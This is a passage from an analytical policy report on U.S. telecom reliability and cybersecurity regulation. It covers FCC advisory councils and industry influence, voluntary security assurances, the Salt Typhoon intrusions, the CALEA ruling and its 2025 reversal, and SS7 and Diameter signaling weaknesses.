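| Backup power, 2007 | Hurricane Katrina | At least 17 months | Fixed hours of power, with exemptions | Never in force; vacated in 2009 |
| 911 networks, 2013 | June 2012 derecho | At least 8 years | Yearly certification, with alternatives | Yearly filing abolished, coverage widened |
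| Disaster cooperation, 2022 | Hurricanes Michael and Ida | 6 years | Duty to cooperate where feasible | In force |

In each of these four cases, the FCC acted after a disaster had exposed a weakness that voluntary measures were supposed to cover. But a serious failure doesn't always lead to a rule. After AT&T's outage of February 2024, for example, FCC staff issued only a reminder. Because all four cases ended in a rule, they can't show how often a failure leads to one.

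The three rules that took effect require companies to report, certify or cooperate, while the one that failed required equipment at most cell sites. Leaving companies a choice of methods may have helped the other rules survive. The 911 rule offers some support for this, since it set fixed hours of backup power, as the 2007 rule did, but accepted alternatives. However, the 911 rule also covered about 7,000 central offices instead of some 200,000 cell sites, many of those offices already had generators, and the FCC had asked for comments on its specific proposals. Four cases with only one failure are too few to show which difference mattered most.

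The cases also do not show how much the rules improved reliability. In its 2026 order, the FCC reported that major 911 outages affecting several states had increased over the previous decade, while the certification rule was in force. Many began in newer parts of the network that the rule did not cover. To measure the rule's effect, the FCC would have to compare outages before and after 2013 in the parts the rule covered, and account for old equipment being replaced over the same period.

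## 1992 to 2026: who sits on the councils and who sets their agenda

The FCC based its 911 rule of 2013 on practices its councils had written, so companies on those councils had helped draft what became their legal duties. Companies that expect a voluntary practice to become binding have a reason to keep its wording mild. How far they can do so depends on who else is on the council, who chose the members and what the FCC asked them to study.

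### How the FCC sets up a council

The chairman of the FCC holds most of the formal power. Under its charter (FCC, 2014), CSRIC exists "at the direction of the Chairman". The chairman appoints its members and leaders, normally for the charter's two years, and picks its subjects. Ajit Pai, then chairman, told Congress in a letter (FCC, 2020) that the chairman identifies the detailed topics, working groups study them and write reports, and the full council votes on the reports.

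A new chairman can therefore change the council's work a good deal. Pai's letter lists 19 reports adopted by CSRIC V, which Tom Wheeler had set up, and seven adopted by CSRIC VI, Pai's first council. When CSRIC IX approved a report on AI threats to networks in June 2025, Brendan Carr, then chairman, told members that the council's reports touched on "a few of the key priorities of mine as chair", according to Communications Daily's *Carr* (2025).

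The FCC has also changed how it finds members. GAO's *Federal Communications Commission* (2004), a study of the agency's seven advisory committees, describes how the FCC approached certain firms for NRIC VII and asked for their chief executives. By 2019 it was inviting nominations from anyone. Companies still had some influence over the choice, since Wheeler has said that he and his staff asked the industry to recommend members, which he defended as necessary to get companies to take part.

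### What the law requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented, given the work it has to do. The act sets no quotas, and an agency can argue that technical work calls for technical members. In 1994 the FCC said it had ensured balance by choosing members for their technical knowledge and for how much network reliability mattered to their organizations. This test favors the industry because reliability matters a great deal to telephone companies. People who need 911 once in ten years also have a stake in reliability, but they have no organization devoted mainly to it.

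For each committee, the agency must appoint a federal employee who calls the meetings, approves the agendas and attends. The agency must announce meetings of the full committee in advance and normally open them to the public, but it can close a meeting to discuss classified or proprietary information.

Working groups are exempt from these rules as long as they report to the full council and the council deliberates before it passes their advice to the FCC, so they can work by telephone and email. In GAO's survey of the FCC's committee members, 79 percent said that subcommittees did more of the work than the full committee. About 68 percent said their full committee deliberated on the subcommittees' proposals to at least a moderate extent. But *Industry Influence on an FCC Advisory Panel*, a 2019 analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that several people who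 knew CSRIC's process said the council often rubber-stamped its working groups' proposals.

The ethics rules also depend on how the FCC classifies a member. A "representative" speaks for an organization and is expected to be partial. A "special government employee" gives a personal expert opinion and must follow conflict-of-interest rules. In 2004 the FCC classified every member of its committees as a representative, including academics, but five of the six university members who answered GAO's survey said they gave only their own expert advice. The FCC agreed to specify whose views each representative would present.

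### Counting the members

The first council had more than 30 members. Five years later, the FCC's *Commission Meeting To Hear Recommendations of the Network Reliability and Interoperability Council* (1997) listed all the members of NRIC III. The table compares that list with the membership of CSRIC X, which the FCC announced in May 2026.

| Members | NRIC III, 1997 | CSRIC X, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
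| Carriers | 16 (39%) | 7 (13%) |
| Suppliers | 4 (10%) | 17 (30%) |
| Trade, standards and research bodies | 13 (32%) | 12 (21%) |
| Government | 2 (5%) | 7 (13%) |
| Public safety | 0 | 6 (11%) |
| Consumer and disability groups | 2 (5%) | 4 (7%) |
| Business users of telecom | 3 (7%) | 1 (2%) |
| Labor | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| Independent experts | 0 | 2 (4%) |
| **Total** | **41** | **56** |

The first three rows make up the industry, which had 80 percent of the seats in 1997 and has 64 percent now. Several members could go in more than one row:

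- **Carriers** include cable, satellite and internet access companies, such as America Online in 1997.
- **Suppliers** include cloud, software and security companies, and firms that sell 911 services.
- **Associations** go with the people they represent. The state utility regulators' association therefore counts as government, and the fire chiefs' association as public safety.
- **Aira**, a company that serves blind people, counts as a disability group because its representative heads its work for blind users.
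- **Southern Company**, an electric utility, counts as a business user, as Boeing does in 1997.
- **Evelyn Remaley**, a senior fellow at the Liberty Bell Project, counts as an independent expert. The other, Brian Scott, is the council's only special government employee.

Industry's share in 2026 would be 68 percent if Aira and Southern Company counted as industry, and 61 percent if the standards body ATIS and the cable research laboratory CableLabs did not. The 1997 figures exclude two associate members from the executive branch. Including them would reduce industry's share to 77 percent.

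NRIC VI had 56 members in 2002. The FCC listed the types of members, including carriers, manufacturers, trade associations, and labor, consumer and government representatives, but didn't say how many there were of each. Richard Notebaert, the chief executive of the carrier Qwest, chaired the council, according to Route Fifty. GAO's survey gives a partial breakdown of the next council, NRIC VII. Of the 37 members who replied, 34 worked for private companies or the federal government, one for a trade association, one for a union, and one for a state or local government. None came from an advocacy group or a university.

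The biggest change since 1997 is in who holds the industry's seats. Carriers and the trade associations that mainly represent them had 24 of the 41 council seats in 1997 and have about 12 of the 56 now. Suppliers don't always want what carriers want, since a rule that makes carriers buy equipment costs carriers money and brings suppliers business. But a supplier may hesitate to argue for such a rule in front of its largest customers.

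Network users still have few seats. All four consumer and disability members of CSRIC X represent people with disabilities, so the council has no general consumer group. It also has no university members.

### CSRIC X

In 1997 and 2002, a carrier's chief executive chaired the council. In 2021, acting FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel acknowledged criticism that the membership "gave private companies an outsized voice", MeriTalk reported. She promised to "right that ship" and made the federal cybersecurity agency CISA a co-chair. The tenth council has two co-chairs: Akhil Gokul of Ericsson, the Swedish equipment maker, and Sean Newell, who heads the Justice Department's national security cyber section.

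The reform changed the leadership more than the membership. By POGO's count, 124 of the 183 members who served from March 2011 to 2019, or 68 percent, represented industry. That is close to the 64 percent for CSRIC X, and the borderline cases could account for the difference.

Carr gave the new council six tasks, each with its own working group:

| Subject | Co-chairs' organizations |
|---|---|
| National security and the market for dark fiber (optical cable that is installed but not in use) | Southern Company, Lumen |
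| Security of submarine cables | Amazon Web Services, Ciena |
| SIM farms (banks of SIM cards that can send calls and texts in bulk) | Palindrome Technologies, CTIA |
| Common causes of "sunny day" outages | Nebraska Public Service Commission, Rural Wireless Association |
| Multimedia and accessibility in newer 911 systems | NENA, T-Mobile |
| Network security, especially ransomware and long-term intrusions | Ericsson, Verizon |

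The co-chairs and lead editors steer the drafting. Nine of the 12 co-chairs come from the industry, including at least one in each group. From 2011 to 2019, industry representatives led or jointly led just over 80 percent of the groups.

The group on "sunny day" outages is unusual because a state regulator co-chairs it. Its subject is difficult because advice on preventing such failures already existed before AT&T's 2024 outage. More practices of the same kind would help little unless the group also found out why carriers skip the existing ones.

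The FCC (2026) set aside the council's first meeting, on June 23, for introductions, procedure and a discussion of the topics. The public could attend or watch online, and send written comments beforehand. The FCC (2026) asked the co-chairs of the six groups to present their members and plans at the second meeting, on September 23, when a quarter of the council's two-year term had passed.

### The charge of capture

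In a 2019 letter to Pai, U.S. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Pramila Jayapal alleged regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Of the council's 22 members at the time, 13 worked for private companies, two for trade groups, six for governments and one for a civil society group. The letter cited three cybersecurity reports, from 2015, 2017 and 2019, in which the council's working groups recommended only voluntary measures.

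The working group that wrote the 2017 report on the security of the SS7 signaling system had 20 members, 15 of them from the private sector, according to POGO's *How Industry Influence at the FCC Risks Our Digital Security*. The group's co-chairs and lead editor were industry representatives, and it had no academics or consumer advocates. Department of Homeland Security officials told Senator Ron Wyden's office that the group had rejected most of the edits from the department's experts.

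Former FCC staff told POGO that the agency relied heavily on the council's advice because it lacked its own experts. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the agency's knowledge was largely limited to telephone networks, even as communications were moving to data networks. One former staff member said the working groups had such a poor reputation that good people avoided them, which would leave even more of the drafting to the industry.

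Critics have made similar complaints about other FCC committees. In 2017 a Santa Monica city employee pointed out that local governments had only three of the 24 seats on a working group about municipalities, as reported in the Center for Public Integrity's *FCC packs broadband advisory group with big telecom firms, trade groups*.

### The reply

Defenders of the councils argue that the people who know how networks fail mostly work for the companies that run or supply them. One committee chairman told GAO that the FCC's staff lacked the committee's level of expertise and that the agency could not afford to hire such experts. Pai said that broadcasters, carriers, manufacturers and software vendors have different interests, and that there is "rarely, if ever, a uniform 'private sector' position" on the council's subjects.

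Pai is right that the companies often disagree, for example over who should pay for a fix. But a carrier and a supplier can disagree about that and still both prefer advice to a rule, and the three reports in the letter to Congress are consistent with a shared preference of this kind. The councils do need technical experts, but that doesn't explain why the experts should also decide whether their advice ought to be binding.

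The other part of the defense is that carriers are more likely to carry out the advice if they helped to write it. The FCC may have had this in mind when it sought chief executives for NRIC VII, since a chief executive can order a company to adopt a practice. But AT&T, which was a member of the council in 1997 and is one now, still neglected six recommended practices before its 2024 outage.

### What the councils asked of their members

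The councils were not fully captured, since they sometimes recommended measures that were expensive or troublesome for their members. In 1992 the first council asked the FCC to lower the threshold for compulsory outage reports, so that its members would have to report many more failures in public. Many of the best practices are also expensive to follow, such as running 911 circuits along two routes, but a carrier can decline to follow them.

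In 2002 NRIC VI adopted a mutual aid agreement for emergencies, ten years after the FCC threatened to impose one. Carriers could choose whether to sign, as Mark reported.

Pai's letter cites emergency alerts as an example of advice that led to a rule. CSRIC IV studied how precisely wireless carriers could aim alerts at the area in danger. The FCC sought comment on the council's recommendations, and in 2016 it required carriers to send alerts to an area that "best approximates" the target. After further advice from CSRIC V, it tightened the rule in 2018 to require that the alert area match the target area. An industry-led council therefore supplied technical groundwork for rules that bound its own members. The example does not show whether the council wanted those rules or only judged them feasible.

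The councils mostly left out ways to hold companies to their advice. Their adoption surveys pooled the companies' answers, and the three cybersecurity reports contained no binding requirements. This omission is the best evidence for the critics, because the councils already knew enough engineering to set a deadline or name the companies that had adopted their advice.

But the FCC had often asked only for voluntary advice. Of the 13 tasks that Pai listed for CSRIC VI and VII, nine explicitly called for "best practices." A council that responds with voluntary advice is doing what the chairman asked, whoever its members are. The FCC can also go further than the council recommends or ignore it altogether, and according to GAO, it can reject a recommendation without comment. Only 54 percent of the committee members in GAO's survey were satisfied with how far the FCC took their advice into account,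 which is evidence against the idea that the committees in general control the agency.

The FCC has overruled the industry most clearly where it had its own information. In 2004 and 2013, it could check the carriers' assurances against years of mandatory outage reports, and it adopted rules the carriers opposed. On the security of signaling and data networks, it had fewer experts and no comparable reports, and it relied much more on what the council told it.

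## 2014 to 2026: cybersecurity assurances in place of rules

In a June 2014 speech at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, then FCC chairman Tom Wheeler said that the FCC could not keep up with attackers by writing prescriptive rules. He offered to let the industry manage its own cybersecurity risk, provided companies could assure their boards, their shareholders and the country that they were managing it well enough.

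The FCC asked the fourth CSRIC to work out what form these assurances should take, and set three conditions. Each company should be able to tailor its assurance to its own needs, the assurance should rest on meaningful indicators of success, and both insiders and outsiders should be able to assess it. Tailoring makes outside assessment harder, because outsiders can't easily compare companies that each report in their own way.

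More than 100 people joined the working group, the largest in the councils' history. Its co-chairs came from USTelecom, a trade association, and Time Warner Cable. The group finished its report, CSRIC's *Cybersecurity Risk Management and Best Practices*, in March 2015.

### Adapting the NIST framework

The group started from a voluntary framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had published in February 2014. The framework divides security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Under these it lists 98 subcategories, such as keeping an inventory of devices. Each describes a result, and the company chooses how to achieve it.

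Five subgroups applied the framework to broadcasting, cable, satellite, wireless and wireline companies. They worked in steps that a single company could copy:

1. **Scope.** Decide which subcategories matter for protecting the core network and its critical services.
2. **Criteria.** Choose how to rank them, for example by how critical each one is, how hard it is to carry out and how much it reduces risk.
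3. **Barriers.** Look up the technology and staff that each one requires, and the obstacles for companies of different sizes. A separate subgroup had studied these for all 98.
4. **Priorities.** Rank the subcategories and work on the most important first.

The resulting rankings were examples that companies did not have to match. This method was new for the councils. CSRIC's charter had called for an update of the 397 cybersecurity practices of 2011, but the group thought reviews every few years could no longer keep up with new technology and threats. The new method is more flexible but harder for outsiders to check, because judging whether a company has ranked 98 subcategories sensibly is harder than asking whether it follows a numbered practice.

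### Three assurances and one measure

The report recommended three voluntary assurances:

- **Company meetings.** A company could meet privately with the FCC and the Department of Homeland Security to discuss how it managed risk and responded to attacks. A federal program for critical infrastructure information would keep what it said from the public and limit how regulators could use it.
- **A sector report.** Starting in 2015, the industry's coordinating council could cover cybersecurity in the annual report it gave the government.
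- **Outreach.** Companies would join a Homeland Security program that promoted the NIST framework, and would produce webinars and guides.

Only the meetings would tell the FCC much about a particular company, and a company with something to hide could stay away.

The group also had to define success, and it accepted the availability of critical services as the measure. It said that if a cyberattack interrupted those services, the network's integrity might need a closer look. It rejected a company's malware infection rate, the number of infected computers on its network and the number of customer complaints because it did not consider these to be measures of outcomes.

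Carriers don't control their customers' computers, so infections on those computers are an imperfect measure of a carrier's own security. But availability is a worse measure of espionage, because spies want the network to keep running. Hackers could be in a carrier's systems for years without reducing its availability.

The group concluded that new regulation was unwarranted, because a rule would encourage companies to meet a minimum standard instead of making their best effort. It also acknowledged that some providers were less capable, often because they could not recover the cost of security in a competitive market. This weakens its argument, since a company that cannot recover the cost has a reason to do less than the minimum.

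### What the industry delivered

The outreach did take place. In October 2017 the Communications Sector Coordinating Council (CSCC), the industry body that was to write the sector report, sent GAO a long list of conferences, webinars and guides. According to CSCC (2017), more than 2,000 people attended a dozen events held in 2016 by NTCA, which represents rural carriers. Attendance figures don't show how many companies then used the framework, or whether their networks became safer.

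The letter also included Verizon's 2013 description of its own approach. Verizon examined many outside standards, including the NRIC and CSRIC practices, and built its own set from them without following every practice. This is a reasonable way to run a large network, but outsiders who know which standards Verizon consults still don't know which precautions it takes.

It is less clear what became of the company meetings. Even if every large carrier had attended one, the promised confidentiality would have left customers and Congress with little to examine. No common measure emerged either. When NIST drafted a section on metrics for the next version of its framework in 2017, the industry urged the agency to promote voluntary self-assessment.

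In January 2017, days before Wheeler left office, FCC staff published a paper on cybersecurity risk. They argued that market forces alone gave internet providers too little reason to invest in security, and that regulators should step in where the market fell short. The FCC withdrew the paper a few weeks later under its new chairman, Ajit Pai. Since the paper had imposed no duties, its withdrawal didn't change companies' obligations, but it gave them less reason to expect the FCC to ask for more than the 2015 assurances.

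### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024, news reports revealed that hackers sponsored by China, whom investigators call Salt Typhoon, had broken into American carriers. The group entered at least eight US communications companies, and officials added a ninth that December. Officials said the hackers could locate millions of people and record calls at will, and that their targets included Donald Trump and JD Vance, then candidates for president and vice president. The FBI later confirmed that the hackers had copied information from the systems carriers use for police wiretaps.

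The hackers used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). A carrier can close a known flaw by installing the supplier's update, or patch.

The intrusions tested the kind of assurance the industry had been giving. In April 2022 CTIA, the wireless trade association, had told NIST that many wireless carriers, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, followed practices in line with NIST's cybersecurity framework. AT&T and Verizon were among the companies the hackers entered. CTIA's statement may well have been true, because a company can organize its work around the framework's general aims and still leave a router unpatched. If so, the government could learn little from the statement about whether the networks were secure.

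### The January 2025 ruling

On January 16, 2025, four days before the change of administration, the FCC released a ruling that carriers already had a legal duty to secure their networks. It based the ruling on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 law that requires carriers to build their networks so that police can carry out lawful wiretaps. In *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025), the privacy group EPIC described the ruling as a response to the hackers' access to those wiretaps.

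Section 105 of CALEA covers interceptions of communications, and access to information about who is calling whom, that take place within a carrier's "switching premises". The carrier "shall ensure" that nobody can activate either without lawful authorization and the involvement of one of its employees. The FCC reasoned from this text as follows:

1. A carrier that must ensure that only authorized interceptions occur must prevent all the others, whether the police or foreign hackers attempt them.
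2. Hackers can reach a well-protected switch through office computers, customer websites or suppliers. The carrier therefore has to secure its whole enterprise.
3. It is unlikely to manage this without basic precautions. The FCC named access controls based on each employee's role, changing default passwords, minimum password strength, and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.
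4. A carrier that fails to patch known flaws would also appear to fall short.

The FCC had already found in 2019 that section 105 obliges carriers to avoid the risk that suppliers of untrusted equipment will secretly tap their switches. The new ruling extended that duty beyond the equipment a carrier buys to how it runs its network, and took effect immediately.

The FCC also proposed a rule that would cover broadcasters, cable systems, satellite companies and others, as well as telephone carriers. According to a draft order that the FCC released in October 2025, each company would have to write, update and carry out a plan for managing cybersecurity and supply chain risks, and take reasonable measures to protect its systems. The rule would legally require risk management similar to what the 2015 report had recommended.

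### The reversal

In February 2025 CTIA and two other trade associations asked the FCC to rescind the ruling. The FCC (2025) rescinded it on November 20 by two votes to one and also withdrew the proposed rule. Chairman Brendan Carr, who had dissented from the January ruling, and Commissioner Olivia Trusty voted for the reversal. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented.

The two rulings read the law differently on four points:

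| Question | January 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Does section 105 need FCC rules to be enforced? | No. A carrier can breach it even without them. | Yes. The FCC can enforce only its own rules, and the courts enforce the statute. |
| Which parts of a network does it cover? | The whole enterprise | The switching premises |
| What is an interception? | Any unauthorized interception, by anyone | Capturing communications as they travel, but not stored data |
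| Did the FCC need public comment? | No. It was clarifying an existing duty. | Yes. It was creating new obligations. |

The majority's best textual argument is about location, since Congress wrote "within its switching premises" into the section. But under the January ruling's reasoning, if hackers reach switches through office computers, a carrier can't ensure the required result at the switch without protecting those computers too. This would support some duties outside the switching premises, though probably not a duty to secure systems that have no connection to a switch.

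On stored data, the majority relied on several appeals courts' reading of the federal wiretap statute, from which CALEA takes its definition of interception. It acknowledged that another appeals court had cast doubt on that reading. Section 105 also separately covers access to "call-identifying information", so a narrow reading of "interception" does not obviously put stolen records of who called whom outside the section. The majority replied that this term is also narrow and does not require carriers to secure all the information they hold.

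The objections about enforcement and public comment concern how the FCC acted. It could have met them by adopting a rule through the normal procedure, as Gomez (2025) argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*. She had proposed a bipartisan rulemaking to refine the requirements, but the majority declined. She also defended the January reading of section 105 and argued that the Communications Act gives the FCC authority to carry it out.

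### Required and voluntary precautions

The majority also had policy reasons. It said the January ruling was too vague to help carriers decide which flaws to fix first, and imposed the same demands on all of them regardless of size or risk. It preferred collaboration, and pointed to steps that the trade associations had described in a letter that October. Some of these steps closely resemble what the January ruling had called for:

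| Precaution | January ruling | Carriers' steps listed by the FCC |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Patch known flaws | Faster patching |
| Access | Controls based on each employee's role | Updated access controls and reviews of remote access |
| Passwords | No default passwords, minimum strength, multifactor authentication | Not listed separately |
| Finding intruders | Not among the basic practices | More searches for intruders and reviews of system logs |
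| Limiting their movement | Not among the basic practices | Unnecessary outbound connections disabled |
| Suppliers | A reason to secure the whole enterprise | Stricter contracts |

The carriers' list is broader and better suited to dealing with an intruder who is already inside a network. Carriers also set up a center for sharing information about threats and a forum for their security chiefs. These measures are useful and support the majority's view that engineers who have studied an attack can design a better response than a regulator can.

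These steps are weaker evidence that a legal duty was unnecessary. The January ruling was in force for most of 2025, so carriers took at least some of them while they had a legal duty to secure their networks and were asking the FCC to remove it. It is therefore unclear how much they would have done without the ruling. The FCC also described the steps as a significant change since January, which suggests that at least some carriers had not been taking them in the decade after Wheeler's speech.

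The commitments are also loosely worded. The order says in one place that providers "have agreed" to additional controls, and in another that "some carriers" have adopted them, where practical and in proportion to the risk. It doesn't identify which carriers took which steps.

Gomez called such commitments "handshake agreements without teeth" and said that after the next breach there would be no standard for judging what a carrier should have done. Gomez also noted that the majority had listed cybersecurity requirements that carriers already faced under securities law, state law and other FCC rules. For example, the FCC had recently required submarine cable operators to have cybersecurity plans, much like what it had just declined to require of other companies. Gomez took the list as evidence that the agency accepts the need for some requirements. But some of those requirements already applied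 to carriers and had not stopped Salt Typhoon, so a new rule would have had to deal more directly with the weaknesses the hackers used.

### The value of an assurance

An assurance is informative only if a company with poor security is less likely to give it than one with good security. Suppose a share *s* of carriers are secure. A secure carrier gives the assurance with probability *a*, and an insecure one with probability *b*. The chance that a carrier giving the assurance is secure is then

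*P* = *sa* / [*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*].

In this hypothetical example, half of all carriers are secure, and 95 percent of those give the assurance:

| Insecure carriers that also give it (*b*) | Chance that a carrier giving it is secure (*P*) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 51% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 10% | 90% |

In the first row, the assurance barely improves on the 50 percent that the FCC could have assumed without it.

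The lack of a common measure raises *b*, because an insecure carrier can choose a measure on which it does well. It might truthfully report that its services were available 99.99 percent of the time, or that its practices align with the NIST framework.

In a confidential meeting, a company may admit a weakness that it would never publish, and publishing it could help attackers. The FCC made good use of confidential outage reports after the 2012 derecho, but carriers had to file those reports, and the FCC decided what they contained. In a voluntary meeting, the company decides what to reveal, and nobody outside the meeting can contradict it.

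AT&T and Verizon have said that their networks are now secure. Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, carried out assessments that could help test this claim, and both carriers confirmed that the assessments exist, according to a statement from Senator Maria Cantwell published by the Senate Commerce Committee. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, first asked the carriers for documents in June 2025, but they refused to hand over the assessments. In a February 2026 letter, she asked the committee to question the carriers' chief executives (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). Mandiant and AT&T declined to comment, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026).

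The carriers may fear that the assessments would leak and guide other hackers, but Congress often handles secret material, and an outside assessment would be far more informative than a carrier's word. Their networks may be secure, but the refusal shows that under a voluntary system a carrier can make a reassuring claim and withhold the best evidence for or against it.

A voluntary assurance can also lapse. A carrier that speeds up its patching this year can slow down next year to save money, and the voluntary commitments don't oblige it to tell the FCC. The FCC would need much longer to respond. It has withdrawn its proposed rule, so it would have to start again with a new proposal and another round of comments. Unless it relied on another law, it would also have to explain why it was departing from its 2025 reading of CALEA.

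### Congress and the courts in 2026

The reversal may have a procedural flaw. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and the FCC had not sent the reversal to Congress. The FCC told GAO that the reversal was a decision in an individual proceeding, not a rule. In July 2026, responding to a request from Cantwell, GAO disagreed in *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). It reasoned that the reversal applied to all carriers and set future policy, whereas an individual proceeding applies existing law to particular facts.

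If the FCC submits the reversal, Congress will have 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove it. Disapproval would probably revive the January ruling, but the president could veto the resolution. GAO's reasoning partly supports the FCC, because GAO found that the January ruling had the character of a rule too. That finding is consistent with the majority's complaint that the FCC should have asked for public comment before issuing the ruling.

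The Congressional Review Act is also at issue in a case about the FCC's 2023 data breach rules. Gomez had cited those rules as an example of authority that opponents wrongly called unlawful. A court had upheld them, but in October 2026 the full Sixth Circuit appeals court reheard arguments on whether the act had blocked them (Neenan, 2026, *Judges Probe Bounds of Congressional Review Act*).

In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a bill to improve telecom security by voluntary means. According to *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026), a Commerce Department working group of companies, experts and agencies would write best practices within 18 months of passage and review them every two years or after a major incident. The group would also create a voluntary certification process, with independent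 assessors checking the companies that apply. Cruz said this was better than "rigid federal mandates that quickly become outdated."

Republicans on the Commerce Committee advanced the bill on November 18, while Democrats boycotted the meeting (Johnson, 2026, *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills*). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January, when Democrats take control of the committee. Even if it passes by then, the practices may not be ready until mid-2028, almost four years after the public learned of Salt Typhoon.

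CSRIC published a common set of telecom practices in 2011 and guidance for each segment of the industry in 2015, although a summary of the bill describes such a set as "what is missing". The bill's certification is the more useful addition, because an independent assessor applying common criteria would make it much harder for an insecure carrier to give a convincing assurance. Such a carrier could still decline to apply, and customers and the FCC could draw conclusions from that only if most similar carriers were certified and everyone could see which ones were.

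## 2014 to 2026: repeated advice on signaling security

The Salt Typhoon hackers broke into carriers' computers. Spies can also track a phone without breaking into anything, by sending requests over carriers' signaling networks. CSRIC recommended defenses against this in 2017 and 2018. The FCC urged carriers to adopt them and has asked three times about their progress, but it has not required any of them.

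### Why SS7 and Diameter are weak

Engineers standardized SS7 in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when a few large telephone companies ran the networks and trusted one another. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, they included neither encryption nor authentication, a check on who sent a message. SS7 itself therefore gives a switch no way to check whether the sender has a good reason for a request. A spy's request does no visible damage, unlike the faulty messages that brought down local networks in 1991.

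In the 1990s and 2000s, standards bodies extended the system to mobile phones, still without much thought for security. To deliver calls, a mobile network has to know roughly where each phone is. When a customer travels abroad, the home carrier and the foreign carrier exchange this information over the signaling network. An outsider with access to that network may be able to get it, or to intercept calls and text messages, including the login codes that many companies send customers.

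The location is usually approximate. In 2018 CSRIC described it as a city or an area within one, not GPS coordinates, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Requests Comment on Implementation of Measures* (2024). But repeated requests can be used to map someone's movements, and CSRIC warned government officials to be especially wary.

Outsiders usually get access to the signaling network through real carriers. According to 404 Media, a spy firm can run its own small carrier or lease an address on the network, called a global title, from an existing carrier.

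Diameter does the same work as SS7 on newer networks and has similar weaknesses. It does not encrypt a message's source address, which the FCC says makes it easier for an attacker to pose as a legitimate roaming partner. Most carriers stay connected to SS7 even after closing their own 2G and 3G networks, because they need it for international roaming.

### The advice from 2017 to 2024

In August 2014 the news site Motherboard explained how people could use SS7 to track phones, and in April 2016 the CBS program *60 Minutes* demonstrated it on television. A CSRIC working group began studying the problem that June. The FCC later listed most of what followed:

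| Date | Document | Content | New or repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | CSRIC V report on SS7 | Filter and monitor messages, assess security, share information about threats, encourage customers to use encryption | First in the series |
| August 2017 | FCC notice | Carriers should adopt the SS7 advice | Repeated |
| March 2018 | CSRIC VI report on Diameter | Similar advice, plus secure zones with gateways at the network's edge | Mostly repeated |
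| April 2018 | FCC notice | How far have carriers adopted the SS7 advice, and does it work? | No new advice |
| February 2020 | FCC notice | The same questions about Diameter | No new advice |
| March 2024 | FCC notice | Has anyone tracked customers since 2018? Should carriers report audits? | New questions, no new advice |

Filtering is the main defense. A signaling firewall examines requests as they reach a carrier's network. It can reject those that no outside carrier has reason to send and check others against what the carrier knows about the customer. CSRIC also told carriers to work with signaling aggregators, companies that pass messages between many networks and can notice patterns that a single carrier would miss. Its advice on encryption is more limited, because an encrypted app protects what people say or write, but the network still has to track the phone's location.

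CSRIC repeated much of its SS7 advice for Diameter, which made sense because the two systems have similar flaws. CSRIC VI also reported on the security of emerging 5G networks, according to ATIS, and in March 2021 CSRIC VII reported on a newer protocol for setting up internet calls. EPIC (2024) cited the March 2021 report as a sign that this protocol may have similar weaknesses.

### What carriers told the FCC

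The large carriers say they took the advice. In 2018 T-Mobile told the FCC that it had installed a special firewall for SS7, and AT&T said it extensively blocked and filtered malicious messages. Verizon said it had a signaling firewall and ran penetration tests, in which testers attack a network to find its weaknesses. In 2020 Verizon explained how it had carried out each of CSRIC's recommendations on Diameter. That July the FCC announced that carriers had widely adopted those recommendations.

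These answers are more informative than the councils' pooled surveys because they name companies and precautions. But they came from larger carriers, and the firewalls those carriers reported may not work. In 2024, the FCC asked whether smaller carriers had protected their customers and, if not, why. It also asked how it could have "more visibility" into carriers' precautions and more confidence that they were effective.

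CTIA replied that AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and UScellular had detected no such tracking on their networks since 2018. EFF wrote that CTIA and the three largest carriers said their firewalls were working and that the FCC did not need to audit them or make them report success rates.

Kevin Briggs, a senior telecommunications adviser at CISA, gave the FCC a very different answer. 404 Media reported that Briggs had seen apparently reliable information about the tracking of one person in the United States in March 2022 and three more that April, and about several thousand suspicious messages in May 2022 of a kind that can hide attacks. He called his examples "the tip of the proverbial iceberg". He believed some small US carriers or companies had leased global titles to foreign entities, and that this had probably contributed to the attacks.

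Briggs was relaying other people's reports and did not say which carriers' customers the attackers had tracked. CISA confirmed his position but said he had not written in an official capacity. Still, he was well placed to know, and both his account and CTIA's could be true. The victims may have used other carriers, or the large carriers may have missed the attacks.

A carrier can easily miss an attack if it uses the same rules to block hostile requests and to look for them afterward, because a request the rules don't recognize gets past both checks. The carrier can truthfully report that it has detected no successful attack whether its firewall recognizes 99 percent of hostile requests or only half.

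A penetration test avoids this problem because the testers know how many hostile requests they sent. If a share *m* of such requests gets past the firewall, the chance that it blocks all *n* independent test requests is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If it blocks all of 1,000 test requests, the carrier can be 95 percent confident that *m* is below about 0.3 percent, provided real attackers use similar requests. The FCC would have learned much more from results like this than from a carrier's statement that it had detected nothing.

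### The carriers' difficulties

Carriers can't stop accepting requests from abroad, because roaming depends on them. EFF quotes a 2023 investigation by Gary Miller and Citizen Lab, a research group, that found networks in Saudi Arabia had sent millions of requests for the locations of Saudi phones in the United States. The requests continued for months, several times an hour for each user. A home carrier has legitimate reasons to ask about its own customers, and blocking all such requests could disrupt their service, so an American carrier has to decide how many requests are too many.

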